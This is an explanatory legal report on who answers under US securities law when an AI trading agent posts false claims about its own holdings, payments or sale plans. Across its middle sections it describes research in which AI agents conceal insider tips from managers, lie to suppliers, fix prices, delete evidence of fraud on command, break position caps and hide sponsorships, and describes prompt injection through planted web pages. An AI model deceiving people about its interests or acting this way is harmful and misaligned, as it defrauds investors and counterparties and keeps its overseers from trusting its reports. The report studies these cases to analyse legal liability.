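# Legal responsibility for false public statements by AI agents acting in markets

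## What an AI agent's market statement is, and who could answer for it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as buying shares or posting on a social network, without a person approving each step. In 2026 these agents reached ordinary brokerage customers. Some agents also post in public. The crypto agent Lobstar Wilde, for example, had both a wallet and an X account. Some of these posts concern the agent's own stake in what it is discussing, such as what it holds, whether anyone paid for the post, or whether a sale is coming. If such a post is false and somebody trades on it, a court or regulator has to identify a person or firm to hold responsible. The main US rule, Rule 10b-5, dates from the 1940s and covers fraud in buying or selling securities. In June 2026 the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit wrote that it is unsettled in the United States who is responsible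 when an AI agent causes harm.

### What an agent needs before it can trade and post

Cahill's *The Agent in the Room* (2026), a law firm's primer, describes an agent as having three layers. The first is the model, a large language model that generates each step. The second is the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and runs the loop of planning, acting and checking the result. The third is the user's instructions, which set the agent's goals and limits. Different people often control the different layers, and any of them can change a layer without telling the rest. The output is also probabilistic, so the same instruction may lead to different actions each time it is given. This makes it harder to prove later how a post came about, because running the agent again may not produce the same post.

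A stack like this still can't act in a market until someone gives it money and an account. In May 2026 Robinhood, a US brokerage, began letting customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to other software. According to Robinhood (2026), the agent trades from a separate account and can touch only the funds that the customer puts there. In September the company offered ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that over 150,000 customers had already opened agentic accounts with the earlier, more technical tool. A customer can tell one of the new agents to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. In crypto, the equivalent of the account is a wallet. Coinbase,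 a cryptocurrency exchange, announced its Agentic Wallets in February 2026, and PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* quotes the company as aiming to "give any agent a wallet."

To speak in public, the agent also needs a posting account. X, the social network, requires automated accounts to carry a label, name their operator in the profile and link to an account that a human manages. AI-generated replies need X's approval in advance. If an agent follows these rules, readers can see which person or firm operates it, which they can't do for many human accounts. But none of the requirements for automated accounts concerns what the operator owns.

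On its product page for the new agents, *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood promises that customers can review each trade before it goes through, with approvals on by default. This review covers only trades. The agent's posts go out through a different company's system, so a customer who approves every order may never see what the agent has posted about it.

### The statements at issue

Suppose a small company gives an AI agent a brokerage account and an X account. The agent buys 40,000 shares of another firm's thinly traded stock at $5.00 each. It then posts praise for the stock and says it holds no position. The price rises, the agent sells all its shares at $6.50, and the company makes $60,000. A reader of the post buys 1,000 shares at $6.50. The price then falls to $4.50, and the reader is down $2,000.

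"I hold none" is the simplest kind of false statement to check, since the brokerage records show what was in the account at the minute of the post. But software can't own shares, so the 40,000 shares belonged to the company all along, and a defendant could argue that the agent's statement was literally true. That argument probably fails. Rule 10b-5 also covers half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out, and most readers would take the sentence to mean that nobody behind the account owns the stock.

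Whether "I am not paid for this" is true is also a matter of record, but the agent may not have access to that record. If a promoter pays the company and nobody includes that fact in the agent's instructions, the agent's statement is false, but nothing in its own files contradicts it.

"I am not selling" is harder to assess because it can describe the present or the future. If the company's instructions already tell the agent to sell at $6.50, the statement is false when the agent makes it. If the plan to sell arose only the next morning, the statement may have been true at the time and later become outdated. A plaintiff would have to show which happened.

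The agent could also praise the stock but leave out the 40,000 shares. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P* (2024), summarised by Justia, the Supreme Court held that the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Posting nothing about the stock therefore does not breach that part of the rule. Once the agent posts praise, it has made a statement, and the question is whether the praise misleads without the missing fact.

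### The candidates

The deployer is the person or firm that starts the agent and gives it accounts, money or credentials. In the example, that is the small company. It is the obvious candidate for responsibility because it chose the tool, kept the $60,000, and should be named on the profile under X's rules.

The user is the customer on whose behalf an agent supplied by someone else acts. The user and the deployer are often the same, as in the example. They differ when, for instance, an advisory firm uses an agent to manage a client's savings. The client then profits from a false post without having set anything up. Cahill thinks responsibility depends substantially on who set the agent up and for whom it acted, and adds that customers of a ready-made agent generally can't see how it works.

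The developer builds the model or the agent product, and the two may come from different firms. A brokerage that offers its own agents starts to look like a developer as well. Robinhood resists this. According to Roberts, it holds that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that an agent's suggestions and actions are like a customer asking the internet or a friend. Its terms also put all the risk of the agent's orders on the customer. Those terms may well settle who is responsible between Robinhood and its customer, but the reader who bought at $6.50 never agreed to them. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that contracts between businesses and their AI vendors do not bind consumers or regulators.

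The platform that carried the post, here X, has the weakest connection to the falsehood. A federal statute, Section 230, also generally shields platforms from civil claims over what their users post.

That leaves the agent itself, which made the statement. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a founder who hands a startup's work to several AI agents, one of which produces glowing forecasts for investors. If a human had written those forecasts, we would ask whether they were fraudulent misrepresentations. Kolt calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law because they can behave in ways that comply with or break the law, whatever their legal status.

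That status is only de facto. In law, an agent is a person or entity that agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Cahill warns that the word "agent" is misleading here because software is not a legal person, so it cannot consent to such a relationship, owe duties or bear liability. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that an AI agent can't pay a fine or appear in court. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which reports an analysis by the firm Gamma Law, explains that an AI wallet cannot own property or take on obligations under current US law. The $60,000 in the example is the company's money. Coins in a crypto wallet that only the agent operates also belong to some person or firm, if they belong to anyone, but there may be no broker who knows the name. This is the most realistic way for nobody to end up answering for a statement, since a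 defendant exists in principle but the reader can't find one.

In California, a company can no longer defend itself by saying that its AI agent acted on its own. AB 316, a state law in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that the AI autonomously caused the harm, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. The law does not specify which of the developer, the modifier and the user should pay, and a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim.

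### What the reader would have to prove

Rule 10b-5, in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, applies to "any person" and has three parts. One covers untrue statements of material fact and half-truths. The other two cover schemes and courses of business that defraud, so someone who plans to praise a stock and sell into the demand can also be liable for the scheme. All three parts require a link to the purchase or sale of a security, so a false post about a crypto token that is not a security falls outside the rule.

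When an investor sues privately, the courts require six things. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects 'Price Inflation' Theory of Pleading and Proving Loss Causation* gives the list as the Supreme Court set it out in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005). In plain words, and with the example filled in:

1. A false or misleading statement that is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would take it into account. A reader would surely discount praise from someone sitting on 40,000 shares of a stock that hardly trades.
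2. Scienter, the guilty state of mind: intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. This is the hard one for AI agents, since the software wrote the post and the people at the company may not have known about it.
3. A connection with a purchase or sale. The plaintiff must also have bought or sold. Ninth Circuit's *Introductory Comment*, a note for judges on jury instructions, traces that limit to a 1975 Supreme Court case. Someone who already owned the stock and merely held on because of the post has no private claim.
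4. Reliance. The reader has to have acted on the falsehood.
5. Economic loss, here $2,000.
6. Loss causation: the falsehood, and not something else, brought about the loss.

The stock's thin trading could make reliance harder to prove. Investors sometimes don't have to prove that they read a statement, because courts presume that the price of a stock in an efficient market already reflects public information, including false statements. SCOTUSblog's *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc* (2014) records that the Supreme Court kept this presumption. But Miller Canfield's *SCOTUS Clarifies “Fraud on the Market” Procedure in Securities Class Actions* lists an efficient market among the presumption's conditions, and a stock that few people trade may well not meet it. The reader in the example would then have to show that they saw the post and bought because of it. One person can do that,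 but a few hundred people suing together would struggle because each has a different story, and hardly anyone brings a federal securities case alone over $2,000.

The loss causation requirement would reduce the claim further, because *Dura* held that paying an inflated price does not by itself prove a loss. The first $1.50 of the $2.00 fall in the share price takes the stock back to the price at which the agent bought it. The company would blame the last 50 cents, which takes the stock below that price, on a bad quarter or a weak market. At least $500 of the reader's $2,000 would therefore be in dispute.

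### Private suits, regulators and prosecutors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can bring its own civil case over the same post, and has less to prove. It must still show a material falsehood and scienter under Rule 10b-5, but according to the law firm Daeryun Law, it does not need to prove reliance, economic loss or loss causation. It also does not need to have bought or sold anything.

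The SEC can also go after the company's gain. On June 4, 2026, in *Sripetch v. SEC*, a unanimous Supreme Court held that the SEC can obtain disgorgement, an order to hand over unlawful profits, without showing that investors lost money. Venable's *No Loss, No Problem?* (2026) notes that plaintiffs in private suits must still show a loss. The reader's claim against the small company is worth at most $2,000, while the SEC's starts from the $60,000 gain and could also include civil penalties. According to Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026), in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, it is unsettled whether defendants can demand a jury before a court orders disgorgement, and whether the SEC can seek the money when it isn't feasible to pass it on to investors. That could easily be the case with scattered readers of an X post.

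The SEC can also pursue more people than private plaintiffs can. Rule 10b-5 covers those who make false statements or take part in a fraudulent scheme, but not those who merely assist. The Congressional Research Service's *Lies and Schemes* explains that the SEC can pursue those who assist under a separate provision, Section 20(e) of the Securities Exchange Act. Private plaintiffs cannot use that provision, so a developer who only helped the company may have more to fear from the SEC than from them.

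A prosecution requires the most proof. Section 32(a) of the same Act makes wilful violations a crime, according to *Securities fraud*, a survey in the *American Criminal Law Review*, and the Justice Department has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Civil and criminal cases can proceed at the same time. Sripetch, who had sold his shares at a profit, faced the SEC's civil claim and also received 21 months in prison in a related criminal case, The Daily Record (2026) reported. A court can fine a company, but it can imprison only a human being, and only if that human being's own wilful conduct led to the agent's post.

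Whoever brings the case, it raises four questions in roughly the same order. The first is whether there was a duty to disclose the interest. This hardly matters for the statement "I hold none", because nobody may state a material falsehood to sell a stock, but for silence it can be the only point in dispute. The second is whose statement it was. Under case law, the "maker" of a statement is the person with ultimate authority over it, and software can't be that person. The third is what the maker knew. If the maker knew nothing, the question becomes whether the law attributes someone else's conduct or knowledge to them, as it does when an employee lies for a firm. The fourth is who pays. The company in the example may have spent the $60,000 by the time of the judgment, and would then seek help from the developer under their contract.

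## Why AI agents say false things about their own interests

The small company's agent could falsely post "I hold none" for at least four reasons, and the reader who bought at $6.50 loses the same $2,000 whatever the reason.

An AI agent that praises a stock may falsely deny that its company owns it for several reasons. The agent may have bought 40,000 shares on Monday, crashed overnight, and restarted on Tuesday with no record of the purchase. It may have had the record, but the company had told it only to make as much money as possible, and praise is more persuasive when it seems to come from someone with no stake. Somebody at the company may have written "say we don't own it" into the agent's instructions. Or an outsider who also owns the stock may have put up a web page saying that the company had sold its whole position, and the agent read the page and repeated the claim.

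If someone told the agent to lie, this is ordinary fraud. If an outsider planted text that misled the agent, the outsider committed the fraud, and the company is either a second victim or careless for letting its agent rely on any web page. If the record was lost, nobody meant to deceive anyone, so a plaintiff has to argue that the company let an agent post about its holdings without checking the account. If the agent lied in pursuit of profit, responsibility is harder to assign, because no human decided to say anything false, but the company picked the goal and kept the $60,000. A plaintiff who has to prove scienter needs to know which of these happened, but can't tell from the post alone because it reads the same in all four cases.

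### Wrong records

In February 2026, the crypto agent Lobstar Wilde lost track of what it owned. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a technical account by its developer, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), describes how this happened. Pash had given the agent $50,000 and access to trading protocols. Strangers then created a token named after it, LOBSTAR, and sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet without being asked.

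The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that keeps a running conversation and stores notes in files on disk. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to write down anything important and then compresses the older messages. This conversation crashed before the agent could save its notes, because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit and the model's provider rejected every further request. Pash opened a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old transcripts. From these it recovered its habit of sending small gifts of tokens to people who begged in the replies to its X posts, but it did not learn its balance, which it had never written to a file.

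A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and checked the wallet only afterwards. It saw 52 million tokens, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase, and sent all of it.

Reports of the loss range from $40,000 to $550,000, mostly because they value the same tokens at different times. HodlFM put the market value at the time of the transfer at $441,788, which Pash rounds up to $450,000. The agent's own post and *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) both give about $250,000. The tokens were 5% of the supply, so the $450,000 figure values all LOBSTAR in existence at about $9 million and the $250,000 figure at about $5 million. A new memecoin's value can change that much very quickly. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient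 sold within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, the only one of these figures that is money somebody received. The sale probably brought in so little because few buyers were waiting for that many tokens. SolanaFloor later valued the same tokens at almost $550,000.

Sikder instead attributes the transfer to a decimal error, in which the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent 52,439,000. Pash's explanation seems more likely, because a misplaced decimal point would have matched the agent's entire balance only by chance. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and there was a motive for one, since trading in LOBSTAR generated fees for the agent's wallet. The token saw about $42 million of trading within a day, and the wallet ended the weekend above $300,000. Only Pash could see the session behind the transfer, which was itself public on the blockchain.

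The agent doesn't seem to have said anything false in public about its holdings before the transfer. But it misjudged them by a factor of roughly a thousand, and if a follower had asked what it owned, it would probably have said a few hundred dollars' worth. Checking the wallet before the purchase would have prevented the mistake. A similar check would work for the company in the example, because its brokerage account shows the 40,000 shares throughout. The company could have required its agent to query the account before every post about the stock, so a lost record is a weaker excuse than it first seems.

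Agents also make false statements without any crash, by misreading their source documents. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) at Columbia and New York University had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 public companies. They split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each against the official documents the agents had worked from. Depending on the agent, the documents contradicted 1.17 to 1.77% of claims, but 37 to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. The checking was mostly automatic, but human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 contradictions they looked at.

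Much of the gap between the two rates is a matter of length. The average memo makes about 54 claims, and across all four agents 1.38% were wrong. If errors fell independently, the share of memos with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0138)^54 ≈ 0.53

The actual share was about 40%, so the errors are concentrated in fewer memos, which have 1.9 errors each on average. This clustering is strongest for Codex, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At Codex's error rate and memo length, the formula predicts that 68% of its memos would contain an error. Only 37% did, and those averaged three errors each. Repetition is probably part of the reason. Codex wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the filings, and one memo on Home Depot made that mistake about the same sales figure in three separate sections.

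An agent that writes "not disclosed" makes the same sort of error as one that writes "I hold none", because each fails to find something and reports that it isn't there. An agent with a wrong balance in its notes would likewise repeat the error in every post that draws on them, until someone corrected the notes. The 1 to 2% rate doesn't apply here, because the memos were about other companies, not the writer's own account.

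### Lies that raise profit

In the best-known early experiment on profit-seeking deception, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 trade stocks as an AI investment manager at a simulated firm. The model received an insider tip, traded on it, and left the tip out of its report to its manager, though the prompt had not told it to lie. Researchers still use the scenario, though GPT-4 is several generations old. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), the small open model Llama-3.1-8B traded on the tip and wrote in its private reasoning that the report could not mention it, "to maintain plausible deniability." It credited the trade to further analysis. When the manager asked about foreknowledge, it attributed the profit to luck.

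Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, reran the scenario on two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how strongly each favoured an answer before it picked one. The preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when the manager did not already know about the tip than when the manager did. Concealment thus depended partly on whether it could work, which is some evidence that the denials were not just random errors. But the effect shrank to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen when Shkolnikov phrased the question negatively.

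Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings, to have 20 commercial models each run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, each agent started with $500 and the goal of maximising profit, and was neither told to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbidden to do so. Agents invented company policies to avoid processing returns, passed off defects as normal variation and fixed prices with competitors. They also paid for every token they generated, so deliberation cost money, and some stopped considering refund requests. Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate, based on the agents' reasoning logs, though it remains an open question whether such logs can prove intent in court.

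In one of the similar contests that Andon Labs ran throughout 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered "exclusively from you" when it had also bought from that supplier's competitors, and got a 40% price cut, according to Claude World. This was close to a false statement of interest because, like "I hold none", it was a false claim about the speaker's own dealings that got the speaker a better price. Futurism reported that the same model steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

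Newer models haven't become steadily more honest. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deceptive behaviour by that model, although it joined some price cartels. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to deceptive negotiating, including a lie to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote. In July, Claude Opus 5 also fabricated quotes and broke 11 truces with rival agents, while OpenAI's model broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). A deployer can't assume that the latest model will be as honest as the one it replaces.

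It isn't clear that the lying was profitable. TechFeed reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in the July contest with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had paid customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 across six runs. Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 came from the solo version of the test, in which it had no rivals to deceive.

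The most direct test of whether agents misstate their own positions found very little of it. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, built a simulated trading firm on a single older model, Llama-3.3-70B. Its traders told a manager what position they held, and the simulator recorded their actual positions. In one version the manager divided up capital based on these reports, so a false report might benefit the trader, and traders misreported in 4 of 1,200 decisions. In the other version a false report could gain nothing, and they misreported in 23. Strategic lying would produce the opposite pattern, so most of the 23 look more like mistakes, although the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The reports went to a manager inside the firm, and no trader stood to gain from outsiders buying its stock.

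An AI agent may give a false answer by chance, even when that answer is profitable. Language models usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates. In tests where models mostly preferred the true answer, Shkolnikov found that about one sampled answer in five was false when the sampling settings left a false answer possible. Asking the agent for its reasons afterwards doesn't settle whether it chose the answer. When Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE", their later reports of the choice were spread across all ten, because they had made no choice until they were asked. An agent could likewise invent its later explanation of why it posted "I hold none".

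None of these rates measures how often agents lie in live markets. In Andon Labs' July contest, every complaint to management got the same automated reply and nobody stepped in, whereas a real broker can close an account and a regulator can sue. Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, which may make them behave better or worse. The simulations also leave out the investors who read a post, decide whether to believe it and move the price, so they can't show whether a false statement about an agent's interests would make money or how soon somebody would catch it.

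Agents could also behave worse in live trading than in tests. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) ran eight models as portfolio managers for 30 periods under a cap on position size. All eight kept to the cap for the first ten periods, so a test that ended there would have found no violations. The return target then rose beyond what a compliant trade could achieve, and the average violation rate over the next ten periods was 87.5%.

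### Instructions from the deployer

Many models will conceal wrongdoing if the person in charge tells them to. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional crypto-trading firm. An employee finds evidence of fraud and confronts the chief executive, who harms him and then asks the agent to delete the employee's messages. Each model faced the scenario ten times, and the messages were deleted in 105 of the 160 runs. Seven models deleted them every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. The prompt strongly pressed the agent to obey the chief executive and protect profits, so the experiment measures obedience more than any inclination to cover up fraud.

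Human employees provide some protection against a dishonest boss because some of them refuse to follow dishonest instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

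The same research makes it harder to tell a lie the deployer instructed from one the agent came up with while pursuing profit. Across 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, people cheated more when they could hand the task to an AI, especially when they only had to set it a broad goal, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. A company that tells its agent to "maximise profit" may be hoping it will lie without being asked. Ling and colleagues found a case where a broad goal led agents to break a rule they would not break on request. All eight models refused when the user explicitly asked them to exceed the position cap, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when given only a return target.

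Some evidence points the other way, at least for concealment. Shkolnikov gave one group of prompts a goal (preserve the position's gains) and a reason to hide the tip. Another group also included the tactic, which was to describe the trade as the result of public analysis and not say where the information came from. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. So a goal alone doesn't reliably produce the lie, and a deployer who wants to be sure of it has an incentive to put the tactic in writing, which leaves a document for a plaintiff to find.

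Payment is easier to study than holdings, because a researcher can tell a model that a sponsor exists. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on 12 models acting as assistants on a flight-booking site with sponsoring airlines. When customers asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, the models brought up a sponsored alternative in somewhat over 40% of cases, and in about 70% of those they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. An early version of the analysis put concealment at only 3%, because the model grading the answers also read the assistants' hidden reasoning, where the word "sponsor" appeared.

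The equivalent for an agent that posts about stocks is to praise a stock without mentioning the promoter's fee, which could be a half-truth. An outright denial, such as "I am not paid for this," would go further than anything Maier and colleagues measured. In a related test, they found that a short request for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open models. Somebody scrolling past a post on X can't make that request the way a customer in a chat can.

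People are also bad at noticing when a sponsor is steering them. In the experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants chose sponsored e-books 61.2% of the time with an AI assistant and 22.4% with ordinary search, and most did not detect the steering. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), which reports those figures, found a smaller effect with simulated travellers. An assistant with information about its commissions got 7.7 more acceptances per 100 sessions than a plain factual description of the same trips.

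### Text planted by outsiders

An agent receives both its deployer's instructions and the web pages it looks up as text, and the model can confuse the two. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in something the agent is likely to read. Someone who wants to mislead the agent may only need to plant a plausible false fact, such as a fake filing that shows the company selling its shares.

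*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests the milder method on investment advice. It plants web content that promotes a fund or strategy, then checks whether search agents recommend it. The scoring counts an endorsement even if the agent also suggests consulting a financial adviser, which seems right, since the recommendation still reaches the reader. *AgentDecept* (2026) can put the pressure into the data a tool returns. In one task, the user wants every item rated below 4.2 moved out of a shopping cart, and one of those items, an umbrella, is sponsored. The evaluator then compares the agent's report with what is left in the cart. A test of statements of interest could compare the agent's statement with a brokerage account in the same way.

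Ling and colleagues also tested pressure from third parties, such as clients and counterparties, while keeping the user's own request legitimate. Under this pressure, the violation rate of the weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 29.5% to 48.1%. GPT-5.4's rate was 9.4% with the pressure, slightly below the 11.4% without it. A company's exposure to planted text therefore depends a good deal on which model it chose.

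Several causes can also combine in one event. When the tokens left Lobstar Wilde's wallet, Pash first suspected prompt injection, then decided it wasn't. But outside text, the stranger's story about his uncle, still led the agent to send money. The lost record explains only why it sent a fortune instead of $300.

### Agents that promote tokens

The best-known earlier agents of Lobstar Wilde's type are Truth Terminal, an AI-run X account that helped make the memecoin GOAT famous in 2024, and aixbt, which comments on crypto tokens. Such agents post about assets in which they or their creators may have a stake. Lobstar Wilde had a built-in stake because attention brought trading in LOBSTAR, and trading brought fees to its wallet. Its post about the botched transfer drew 600,000 views, by Pash's account, and within an hour the token's market value was higher than before the mistake.

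Neither these examples nor the experiments include a confirmed case of an AI agent lying in public about its own position. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Brokerage records are private, so outsiders can't compare them with an agent's posts. Anyone can inspect crypto wallets, but an observer has to know who owns them, and a developer can keep a second stake in the same token in a wallet that nobody connects with the agent.

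## When someone who speaks about an asset must disclose an interest in it

US law lets most traders keep quiet about what they own, so their brokerage records can stay private. Somebody can buy 40,000 shares without telling anyone and sell them at a profit, even to buyers who would have wanted to know. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), a printer worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he handled at work and then bought their shares. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because silence is fraud only when the trader has a duty to speak, and knowing something that the other side doesn't know does not by itself create that duty.

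If the small company's agent had posted nothing, buyers of its shares would have no claim under Rule 10b-5, however little they knew about the seller. A trader loses this freedom to stay silent by speaking about the stock, taking certain payments, advising clients or owning a large enough part of the company.

### False claims and half-truths

An agent's false statement that it holds no shares in a company can be fraud even if it had no duty to disclose its holdings. If the agent praises the stock without mentioning its shares, a plaintiff has to show that the praise was a half-truth, and *Macquarie* limits what counts as one. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international shipping rule was about to cut demand for it. SEC rules require companies to discuss such trends in their reports. Investors alleged that Macquarie had not done so, and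 its shares fell about 41% when it revealed a drop in storage business. The Supreme Court held that leaving out information, even when a regulation requires it, is a half-truth only if it makes another statement misleading. It compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with a child who tells a half-truth by saying he had dessert.

The Court left open whether complete silence could violate the parts of the rule that deal with schemes. So there is still some room to argue for liability when the agent posts nothing, but a plaintiff would have to show a duty to speak.

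Whether praise for a stock is a half-truth depends on what the speaker leaves out. Owning a stock is consistent with praising it, and many readers on X probably assume that anyone who recommends a stock owns some. But someone who reads that a company is badly undervalued would be unlikely to guess that the account behind the post already had an instruction to sell at $6.50, 30% above its purchase price. The hidden plan to sell is therefore a stronger basis for a claim than the 40,000 shares alone.

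An agent may post "I am not selling" when that is true, only for the plan to change later. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a speaker must update a statement that later events have made untrue, and old posts often stay public. But a new post must be true when it appears, so an agent that repeats the assurance after the plan changes has made a new false statement. Software that posts many times a day could easily do this.

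### Scalping

Scalping means recommending an asset while secretly planning to sell into the demand. Six times in 1960, the advisory firm in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) bought a stock, recommended it to its newsletter's paying subscribers for long-term investment, and sold it soon afterwards when the price rose. As the New York Law Journal's *Your Word Is Your Bond* recounts, the Supreme Court held that concealing this practice was a fraud on the firm's clients even if its recommendations were sincere.

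*Zweig v. Hearst Corp.* (1979) extended the principle to a newspaper columnist who bought discounted shares in a company, praised it in print and sold some of them as the price rose. The plaintiffs were selling their own business in exchange for shares in the same company, and they received fewer shares because the column had pushed up the price. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let them sue even though they hadn't relied on the column.

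A year later *Chiarella* tied the duty to disclose to relationships of trust, and a columnist has no such relationship with strangers. The SEC's case against Steven Gallagher, a Twitter user, shows how a duty might arise without one. SEC (2021) alleged that he secretly built up holdings, urged his followers to buy in thousands of tweets, and sold while still recommending the stocks. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel refused to dismiss the case because Gallagher had a duty to "tell the whole truth", according to Perera (2023), in *Twitter User Can't Nix SEC Suit Over Penny Stock Ploy*. Because he had chosen to tweet about stocks he owned, he had to disclose that he was selling them.

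A jury later found fraud for all 31 stocks at issue, as Bloomberg Government's *Penny Stock Promoter ‘Alexander Delarge’ Liable to SEC for Fraud* (2025) reported. Castel denied a new trial in June 2026, and a final judgment on remedies was still pending in July.

On this reasoning, the small company risks liability as soon as its agent praises the stock while a sale instruction is in place, even if the agent denies nothing and the company has no relationship with the reader. But Castel's ruling is a trial court decision, so other judges are free to disagree.

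### The prosecution of Andrew Left

Andrew Left, a short seller who published as Citron Research, is the closest human parallel to an AI agent that misstates its own interests. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back, or "cover", at a lower price. Left also bet on rising prices. The government set out to prove that he misled people about his own positions, plans and independence, not that he was wrong about the companies he discussed.

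Federal prosecutors charged Andrew Left in July 2024. The Justice Department's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026) accuses him of running a scheme from 2018 to 2023, under Section 1348 of the federal criminal code, and adds separate counts under Rule 10b-5. It alleges that he would take a position, often with options due to expire within days, post about the stock, and close most or all of the position within hours or even minutes.

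His post about Roku, a streaming company, comes closest to "I hold none". On the morning of January 8, 2019, Left shorted the stock, called it "uninvestable" at 9:41, and had closed the position by 11:03. He had made at least $700,000 that morning. At about 1:20 p.m. he deleted the post and wrote, "To clarify, we are watching ROKU from the side." By the indictment's timeline, he no longer had a position when he wrote this, so the sentence was literally true. It was misleading because it suggested that he had stayed out of the stock. The same would be true of the small company's agent if it sold all 40,000 shares and then posted "I hold none".

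The XL Fleet trade is the closest match to "I am not selling". In December 2020, when the stock was trading at about $25, Left posted "Citron long $XL tgt $60" four minutes after placing an order to sell at $27.50. That order served the same purpose as the company's instruction to sell at $6.50. In 2018, he predicted that Nvidia would reach $165 when it was near $144, then sold within two hours at roughly $150 to $151, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. The stock had risen only about a third of the way to his target.

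Journalists sometimes asked Left directly about his positions. On the day he attacked Cronos, a cannabis company, a CNBC host asked whether he was still as short as he had been that morning. Left replied that he had covered only a "small size", when he had already covered about 61% of the position. When CNBC asked him about Beyond Meat in 2019, he answered "Yes I shorted some today". This was true, but it did not disclose that he had already covered about 98% of that short.

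The indictment also alleges that hedge funds gave Left a share of their profits in return for advance notice of his posts, and that he disguised the payments with invoices for consulting work he had not done.

Left's lawyers argued that his reports contained no false statements and that a duty to reveal his trading plans would be compelled speech, according to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026). They also argued that his readers had lost nothing that the fraud statutes protect, because they got the shares they paid for at the market price. Left testified, and Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question* quotes him as saying, "Everything I wrote was what I believed to be true."

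In 2024 a Texas judge accepted the argument about readers' losses and dismissed charges against social media promoters who allegedly made $114 million by misrepresenting their own trades, reasoning that their followers had lost only information. The promoters conceded on appeal that the indictment adequately alleged deception. Engelhardt (2025) reinstated the charges in *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu*, relying on *Kousisis v. United States*, a recent Supreme Court decision which held that tricking someone into handing over money is fraud even if they receive something of equal value. The dispute matters less for civil claims, because the SEC never had to show a scheme to obtain money or property under Rule 10b-5, and a private plaintiff has to prove a loss in any case.

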